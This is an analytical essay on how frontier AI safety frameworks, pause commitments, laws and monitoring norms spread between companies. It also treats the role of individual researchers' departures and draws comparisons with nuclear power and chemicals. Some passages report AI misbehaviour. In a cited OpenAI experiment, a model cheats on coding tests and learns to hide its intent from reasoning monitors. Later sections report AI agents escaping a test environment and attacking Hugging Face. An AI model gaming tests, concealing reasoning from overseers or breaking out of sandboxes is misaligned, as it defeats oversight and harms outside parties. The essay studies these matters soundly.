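*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten were among the original sixteen Seoul signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and Magic, a coding start-up. The six signatories that had not published were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the days around the Paris summit, when xAI also released a draft. This timing looks more like a response to a deadline than like companies persuading one another one at a time.

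Pause commitments also spread unevenly among the twelve companies on METR's list. Six state conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI do so only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither. The four whose frameworks contain no condition for halting development (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) had all promised in Seoul not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

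Even the companies that still promise to pause do so on different terms. Meta makes a firm promise that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. But the threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that was no more capable than a competitor's might not reach it.

Google DeepMind has since loosened its terms. In 2024 it said it would pause development or deployment, or add protocols, until the safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires deployment safeguards for a model with dangerous potential for misuse only before external release, not for internal use or further development, though the model's weights must still be adequately secured. Two months before that framework appeared, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause unilaterally.

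Companies adopted an exception to the rule more readily than the rule itself. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might keep scaling if reckless competitors left it no better option, provided it said openly that this was no longer safe. Anthropic rejected one form of this reasoning in its first policy, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to pose one. But in October 2024 Anthropic allowed for lower safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, and OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind treats the added risk from a release as probably low if equally capable public models have few safeguards.

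METR's proposal contained both the thresholds and the pause, so a shared source cannot explain why companies adopted the thresholds more readily, and they must have chosen between the two. The obvious explanation is that a threshold needs only a few researchers to write and test it, while a pause can lose a company its lead. As in the Moran process, a practice with a small disadvantage still has some chance of taking over, but a large disadvantage leaves it almost none. However, leaders who doubted the danger would have made the same choice, so this pattern does not prove that incentives caused it.

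### How alike are the results?

Companies' safety frameworks differ in quality, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but they should be about equally good if companies copied the best practices they could find. In December 2025, the paper's researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

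A company that copied all its peers' leading practices would reach 54% overall, but the room for improvement differs between parts of the framework:

| Part of the framework | Best of all companies combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though copying should be easiest there because companies can also borrow from older industries. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These low scores fit DiMaggio and Powell's suggestion that a practice can spread in form without much of its substance.

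The criteria follow a scheme that SaferAI's staff helped devise, so a low score partly measures how much a company's framework differs from SaferAI's idea of a good one. The scores are also based on what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that sixteen companies had kept eight promises that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and checked them against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

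Companies that made almost identical promises thus had very different records. Some of the differences have innocent explanations. A company that kept its security measures secret scored zero on them, some signatories build few models of their own, and Apple signed a year after the first group.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety practices. This is consistent with their having learned from each other. But all six were also among the first seven signatories, and they include the largest and most closely watched companies. Sixteen companies are too few to separate the influence of peers from the effects of size, scrutiny and early commitment.

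### How a company format became law

California, New York and the European Union have each written the companies' format into law, which makes a framework much harder to abandon.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer's framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although SaferAI's researchers say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

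New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments again kept the requirement to publish a framework but dropped the prohibition.

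The European Union kept more of the original idea. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and may continue developing the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Developers can also refuse to sign and show compliance another way, as Meta chose to do in July 2025.

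These laws protect the format of safety frameworks better than their content. A California developer can no longer withdraw its framework, but it can replace a strict promise with a loose one if it publishes its reasons. It may have a motive to do so, because the state can fine it for breaking a promise but not for promising little. A million-dollar fine is small for these companies, but an official finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules could do more damage, both with customers and in other lawsuits.

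### What models write in their reasoning

A more recently proposed norm is that developers should not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or harmful plans. Penalising these signs in training, though tempting, may teach a model to stop mentioning what it does rather than to stop doing it. Developers would then be unable to detect the behaviour by reading the reasoning.

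OpenAI gave a version of this argument in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1. It wrote that it could not train the model's reasoning to comply with its policies if it wanted to monitor that reasoning, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. In March 2025 its researchers tested the effects of training a model's reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on programming tasks it could cheat on, for instance by making a test pass without solving the problem. When they penalised reasoning that revealed its intention to cheat, the model eventually learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

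That July, about forty researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes. They warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor reasoning, for example by training directly on what models write. They asked developers to measure how informative the reasoning remains and to consider this when deciding how to train and release models. They did not call for a ban on all penalties.

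OpenAI made the argument first, and researchers at its competitors later endorsed a version of it. This looks like imitation, but the companies could also be responding to the same evidence, since a published experiment gives every developer the same reason to adopt the practice, whoever ran it. Agreement based on shared evidence is more robust than a cascade, because each company can repeat the experiment instead of guessing what its competitors know.

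Developers also give up little by following the norm. It delays no release, and ignoring it makes it harder for a developer to catch a misbehaving model. Outsiders cannot see what a company penalises in training and usually learn of a lapse only if the company reports it, so concern for its reputation gives a company little reason to comply.

### Imitation or a common cause?

At least three common causes in the history of safety frameworks could have produced the same pattern as copying: governments, METR, and people who moved between organisations.

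Governments acted almost as early as Anthropic did. In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers for their safety policies, and six published them on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended "responsible capability scaling", including preparations to pause. OpenAI already described its planned Preparedness Framework in its reply to Donelan's request, so it might have published something similar that winter even if Anthropic had not.

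The names that Google DeepMind used for its framework also suggest government influence. In 2024 it called the general approach "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's phrase, rather than "responsible scaling", the term METR and Anthropic used. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published just before the Paris summit, changed the term to "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", which is close to the language of the Seoul commitments. By 2026 it was "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", which resembles the wording of the EU code. A company that was mainly imitating Anthropic would have had little reason to keep changing the name this way.

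METR supplied ideas to several companies, so similar frameworks may have a common source rather than being copied from one another. It advised both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and METR's *Published company policies* offers example frameworks and help to any developer that wants to write one. The use of effective compute to time tests suggests that the frameworks are related, but does not show whether Google DeepMind took the idea from Anthropic, OpenAI or METR.

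The people involved also overlapped. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in 2024 he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. In its 2023 proposal, METR also thanked Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, for help with framing and language. Allan Dafoe, Anca Dragan, Shane Legg, Dave Orr and Rohin Shah worked on Google DeepMind's framework and later helped write the joint paper on written reasoning. California's law, Senate Bill 53, may also have origins outside the companies' policies. METR noted in September 2023 that state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote the bill, had already discussed responsible scaling in a press release.

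It is therefore hard to prove that companies directly copied the framework as a whole from one another. Governments' requests and deadlines explain well why so many companies published frameworks, and when they did so. Imitation is more plausible for particular clauses, such as the exception that applies when competitors act recklessly, which Anthropic and OpenAI adopted within six months of each other. But METR had suggested such a clause before either company adopted it, and every developer stood to gain from having one.

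But a common cause does not make an outcome inevitable. Suppose that in some reruns of history Christiano and his colleagues had proposed a licensing scheme in 2023, or had never founded an organisation to test models. Anthropic, its competitors and the British government would all have lost the same source of ideas, and their policies might have changed together. If most of the twelve companies that agreed on frameworks got the idea, directly or indirectly, from the same few people, their agreement is much weaker evidence that frameworks were bound to appear than it would be if each had arrived at the idea independently.

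## The view that particular people make the difference

Christiano did his work on what became safety frameworks after he left OpenAI early in 2021. On the view that particular people make the difference, many practices have histories like this. A company tests its models or publishes its results because somebody there insists on it, and the practice weakens when that person leaves, even if customers, investors and laws stay the same.

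In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think their organisation is getting worse can leave (*exit*), or they can complain or try to change things from within (*voice*). A credible threat to leave makes a complaint more effective. But people who leave stop pressing for change, and those who care most about quality tend to leave first. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway. When its service declined, the customers who would have complained loudest switched to lorries, and the managers, who could count on public money, felt little pressure to improve. *Loyalty* matters in his account because it keeps the people who care most from leaving before they speak up.

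If the view is right, a practice should weaken soon after its main advocate leaves and appear at the company the advocate joins. It should also survive a change in incentives as long as the advocate stays.

### Three places to look for an effect

A departure can affect the company that somebody leaves, the company that they join or found, and public opinion.

Suppose ten senior researchers vote on whether their company should keep a costly test, and six are in favour. If two of those six leave, the test has only four votes out of eight and loses its majority. The company drops it, even though nobody has changed their mind and the test costs the same as before. If the company hires two replacements, each with a 50% chance of favouring the test, the test regains its six votes only if both favour it, which has a probability of 25%.

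Much of the effect on the industry then depends on where the two go. If they join a rival where eight of ten researchers already favour the test, they change nothing there, and the industry ends up with one fewer company that runs it. If they start a company, it can run the test from the beginning. But the industry then has another competitor, and in most of the race models described earlier, developers rush more when there are more of them.

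People who leave can also speak to the public more freely. A researcher who gives up valuable shares to issue a warning is more believable than one who loses nothing, and the warning can reach other companies through legislators and customers. However, a person can resign only once, whereas someone who stays can object repeatedly.

### Managers who move and scientists who die

A person's effect on a company is hard to measure, because people often leave when the company is already changing. Economists have found partial ways around this problem in other fields.

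In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar studied about 600 large American firms from 1969 to 1999, following roughly 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. If a firm borrows heavily under one finance chief, and that person's next firm also starts to borrow more, the finance chief is probably the reason. Bertrand and Schoar accounted for each firm's permanent characteristics, the year, and changing conditions such as the firm's size, then added a separate term for each manager.

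Including the managers raised the share of variation in return on assets that their model explained from 72% to 77%, so the managers accounted for almost a fifth of the previously unexplained variation. A manager at the upper quartile raised a firm's return by about 3 percentage points, and one at the lower quartile reduced it by about the same amount. They also found differences between managers in investment, acquisitions and borrowing.

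But managers do not move at random. A board that wants to borrow more may look for a manager with a reputation for borrowing. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). When a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the firm, such as death or ill health, the firm's policies changed no more than usual. They changed more than usual only after other departures. This suggests that boards choose managers for their style, and that the new manager carries out a change the board had already decided on.

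Sudden deaths are closer to an experiment than resignations are, because they do not depend on where an organisation is heading. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly with similar co-authors of scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline depended more on whether they had worked on similar topics to the scientist who died than on whether they had worked nearby, so losing the scientist's ideas probably mattered more than losing personal contact.

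Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later looked at whole research fields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), using the deaths of 452 eminent scientists who were still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth fewer articles in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. The articles by these other scientists were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some outsiders had apparently stayed away while the eminent scientist dominated the field.

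If AI companies resemble life science, losing a leading safety researcher would slow close colleagues' work a little without ending it, and newcomers with other ideas might take up the subject. I would not extend the comparison from research output to decisions, because one person's objection to a release either stops it or does not, while research accumulates gradually.

### The exit that produced Anthropic

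Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy, left around the same time, as did Jack Clark and several other colleagues, and together they founded Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that he had left over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. In Hirschman's terms, he had given up on voice, meaning the attempt to change an organization from within.

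OpenAI was becoming more commercial while he still worked there. By the end of 2020 it had created its capped-profit subsidiary, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and begun to sell access to GPT-3, so the exit cannot have caused any of this. Safety research at OpenAI also continued after the exit. Jan Leike, who had worked at DeepMind, arrived in January 2021 to lead research on *alignment*, which means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. A year later, OpenAI made models trained on human feedback the default for its customers.

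The effects on the new company are much easier to see. Anthropic published the first safety framework, and its founders designed an unusual structure to protect the company's purpose. In 2022 they held back an early version of Claude, partly for fear of speeding up a race. The delay did little to slow the industry, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude commercially the following March.

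Amodei (2026) believes that Anthropic has also changed its competitors, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how this happens in recruiting. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. If he is right, the founders' choices changed their rivals' incentives, and the rivals responded. But he names no practice or company in this passage, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. He also concedes that a company at the front accelerates the whole field.

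Anthropic's founding is therefore evidence that particular people make a difference, but mainly to one company. Without this departure or a similar one, Anthropic would not have been founded, and the practices unique to it would probably not exist. It is much less certain that the industry as a whole became more careful, because the new company was both a cautious developer and a fast competitor.

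### The board crisis and the Superalignment team

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said that he had not been consistently candid with it. A law firm later reviewed the episode. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the cause was a breakdown in trust, and the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Many people outside the company had assumed that the dispute was about safety.

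About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Few boards could resist a threat from so many of their staff. Money probably made the threat stronger, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

The nonprofit board kept its legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but three of the four directors who had used it against Altman lost their seats when he returned. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had regretted his vote within days and signed the letter.

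Sutskever and Leike also led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people, promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *openai fires two ai safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's own account, in which he had refused to sign the staff letter and had later annoyed the company by sending the board a memo about its weak security. He denied leaking anything confidential.

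Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's record in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, writing that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and helped to pioneer tests for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI then dissolved Leike's team and moved its members to other groups.

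If Leike's complaint was accurate, the team had been losing out for months before he left, and his departure was at least as much a result of the change as a cause of it. Some of the work continued without him. Ten months later, for instance, OpenAI published its experiments on penalising what models write in their reasoning. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research there, and Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

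The resignations had a quicker effect through the press. Within days, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The company had used these agreements for years, but less than a week after the report it told former employees that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the promise. Here a departure did change a practice, though it was publicity that made the practice hard to keep.

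### OpenAI's exits and firings in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. In the same month Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. The company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain the interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganisation in one place as the occasion for Heidecke's exit and in another as its consequence, so the order of events is uncertain. But OpenAI had already placed its safety staff under a research leader once before, less than two years earlier, so it had begun to bring safety under research before Heidecke left.

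The next change is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) writes in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The Next Web, which published the article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the Financial Times report, though the Financial Times had not withdrawn it.

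On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang for mishandling sensitive information. All three had recently posted about AI safety on X, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Three weeks before the announcement, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

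The two sides explain the dismissals differently. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. They also deny leaking a story about Astra to The Information, and say that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders.

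OpenAI did not publish its evidence. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026)). After the letter appeared, the company repeated that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). An outsider cannot tell from this whether OpenAI punished a breach of confidence, dissent, or both.

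The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations in its pilot of embedded assessments. The others were Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start. But many safety researchers thought that the pilot fell far short of the "employee level" access that Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that the company presented the pilot as a way to keep its promises under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

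The company had thus agreed to outside assessment before the firings and went ahead with it afterwards, so the assessment did not depend on these three people. The narrower access may have resulted from the affair, but the company might have restricted outsiders anyway once its lawyers had considered the details. The firings may also have made many other employees less willing to speak, though this is very hard to observe. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to do so.

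### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 at the age of 27, worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not on safety. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was acting responsibly. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Estimates of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, so the company can't have lost much experience when he left.

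Nearly all of his influence came through the public. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. Seniority does not explain the difference, since Leike had led a research programme.

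The blogger's explanation is that people still inside the companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan yet. Once a few employees had spoken openly, it became easier for others to do so. Preparation also helped, since the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. Both companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, which made his warning more believable than it would have been a year earlier.

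On 12 September Amodei called for slower development and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Altman made a similar pledge the same day. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Around the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development.

Most of this was already under way when Coxon resigned. More than a thousand employees had signed the pacing petition in July, both companies had paused some of their evaluations, and Sanders had been drafting his bill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes his change of mind to AI's faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, and does not cite Coxon as a reason. His three-stage plan, which includes an international stage, probably took more than four days to work out, although the resignation may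 have hurried its publication. Amodei also did not adopt Coxon's suggested remedy, a possible temporary ban on making models more capable. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

Amodei also had an incentive to favor a slower race, which benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

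Resignations over safety had become fairly common by then. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes several within a single week in February. Suppose the chance of a public resignation of this kind is 30% each month (an invented figure). The chance of at least one in the four months from July to October is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In most reruns, somebody would have resigned in protest soon after the summer's incidents, but that person would rarely have been Coxon.

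### Researchers who stay

Hirschman's distinction suggests that the people who stay may matter more than those who leave. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an October article for Axios, that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Brockman had also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised.

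An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation. The company has plenty of internal debate, the spokesperson said, but its policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology and how quickly the technology's capabilities are advancing.

Employees may overestimate their own influence, and companies have a reason to deny yielding to pressure, because admitting it would invite more. The safety incidents, the rapid progress and the open dissent also came within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Curi's sources close to the companies also say that executives were responding to a growing political backlash. Once they considered some regulation inevitable, they tried to shape it instead of opposing it.

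Brockman's donation is better evidence of personal influence than the bills are. Several companies and many legislators helped shape the bills, but one executive could cancel the donation, and employees had objected specifically to the group it was for. The political backlash, though, would have been a reason to cancel it even if employees had not objected.

Individual researchers can also influence what their colleagues ask for. Wang coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown, according to the letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni. The petition that adopted the term collected 394 signatures at OpenAI, about a third of the total. Without her, the petition might have used another word, and it is unknown whether as many people would have signed it.

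### Exits as symptoms

The main objection to this view is that people leave because the incentives have already changed, so their departures are a sign of the change rather than its cause. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes versions of the same sequence at Meta, Google and OpenAI. A company sets up a team to worry about harm and gives it priority for a while. Then executives lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over and the team's funding shrinks. Some members protest in public, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. If the same thing happens at different companies with different people, it is hard to argue that the people are the cause.

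Leike's exit fits this sequence well. Anthropic's case fits the view less well, because the company dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026 even though Amodei has led it from the start. If particular people make the difference, a practice should be least likely to be dropped while its advocates are in charge.

Still, a departure can be both a symptom and a cause of change. In the example of the ten researchers, the two may have left because managers had begun to cut corners, but their exit also removed the votes that kept the test going. Such exits make a small shift in incentives larger. They can also make it harder to reverse, since the people who would have argued for going back now work elsewhere.

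A second objection concerns the researchers who stay. Curi reports that competition for talent has pushed the pay of the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such people. By this argument, a company that adopts a precaution to keep researchers is responding to one more incentive, and it does not matter who the researchers are.

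That depends on how many of them care and how strongly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precaution costs a company $300 million and that each top researcher who leaves costs it $50 million. If five would resign when the company dropped the precaution, it saves money by dropping it. If seven would, it saves money by keeping it. The market sets a researcher's worth to the company but doesn't determine their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe. With so few people involved, one researcher who persuades two colleagues can change which choice is profitable.

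## What other concentrated industries show

Frontier AI developers have existed for little more than a decade, too short to see which of their practices will last. Nuclear power, chemicals, DNA synthesis and aircraft manufacturing have longer records, and in each of them a small group of firms has strongly influenced how safely the whole industry works. For each industry, one can ask whether a single firm, person or accident set its safety norms, or whether incentives would have produced them anyway.

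### A submarine engine in civilian power stations

Most nuclear power stations use *light-water* reactors, a type the US Navy developed to drive submarines. Ordinary water cools the fuel in these reactors and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Canada built reactors that use heavy water instead, while Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors that use graphite to slow the neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, notes that light water had a reputation for being inferior to other technologies, and attributes its dominance mainly to the Navy's early adoption and heavy development of it.

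Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's programme, needed a compact reactor quickly. His team tried pressurised water and liquid sodium as coolants. The water-cooled *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955. The sodium system on a second submarine leaked, and the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled reactor. Meanwhile the US government wanted a civilian power station soon, for prestige, and Rickover's team had a design left over from a cancelled aircraft carrier. The station built from that design, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957.

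Westinghouse and General Electric, which had built reactors for the Navy, then sold light-water plants to utilities at fixed prices and lost money on many of them. Each order gave engineers more experience with light-water reactors and made the next plant less risky to buy. In Arthur's model, increasing returns of this kind produce lock-in. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and switched to light-water reactors.

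The Navy had good reasons to choose this reactor for submarines. Its compact core produces a lot of heat in a small space, which is an advantage inside a hull but gives operators in a power station less time to act if the cooling fails. Civilian safety practice, including backup pumps and thick containment buildings, developed around a reactor that nobody had chosen for civilian safety.

Incentives could have favoured light-water reactors even without the Navy. These reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States had large enrichment plants built for weapons. Britain, France and Canada had little or no enriched uranium to spare and began with designs that run on natural uranium. Light water might therefore have won in America in most reruns of history, though perhaps in a less compact form. Its later success abroad is weak evidence of its merits, because by then it had a long lead.

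### One operator's accident threatens the rest

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and part of a reactor's core melted. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Before the accident each had kept largely to itself. Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they came together because another accident at any badly run plant could have turned the public and the government against every nuclear operator, including the careful ones.

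The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) describes INPO's methods in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report on the 2010 spill. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other operators, inspects each site every two years. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 companies in a closed room. Any executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain the grade on the spot.

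Besides embarrassment, poorly rated plants face higher premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer sees the grades. INPO also reports serious problems to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. In the 1980s inspectors found staff asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The regulator shut the plant down, INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and by 1988 several top executives had lost their jobs.

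In September 1977, a valve of the same type as the one that failed at Three Mile Island had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and an operator found the fault after about 20 minutes. The near miss attracted little attention, and the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The industry apparently needed a public disaster before it would act together.

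Such an accident was likely sooner or later. The United States had about 70 reactors in 1979. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 50% over ten years and 75% over twenty. If history were rerun many times, an accident at another plant and in another year would usually have given the operators the same reason to cooperate.

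The form of cooperation is less certain. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, and many of his staff also came from the nuclear Navy. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up a certification system called SUBSAFE within 54 days, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. Without former Navy officers to hire, operators might have created a much looser body.

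Offshore oil is a useful comparison because many of the same companies drill in both American and European waters. From 2004 to 2009, the industry's death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters, according to the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain began to require a *safety case*, in which an operator must show that it has identified and controlled the hazards of its own platform. American regulators proposed something similar, but the industry's main lobby, the American Petroleum Institute, resisted it for years. The United States made such a system compulsory only after Deepwater Horizon.

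The firms and the technology were much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so regulation probably explains much of the gap in deaths. Regulation depended partly on where the first great disaster happened. This is one way an accident and incentives can both be responsible for a practice. The accident changed the law, which then changed firms' incentives to drill carefully.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

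In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety code called Responsible Care the following year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

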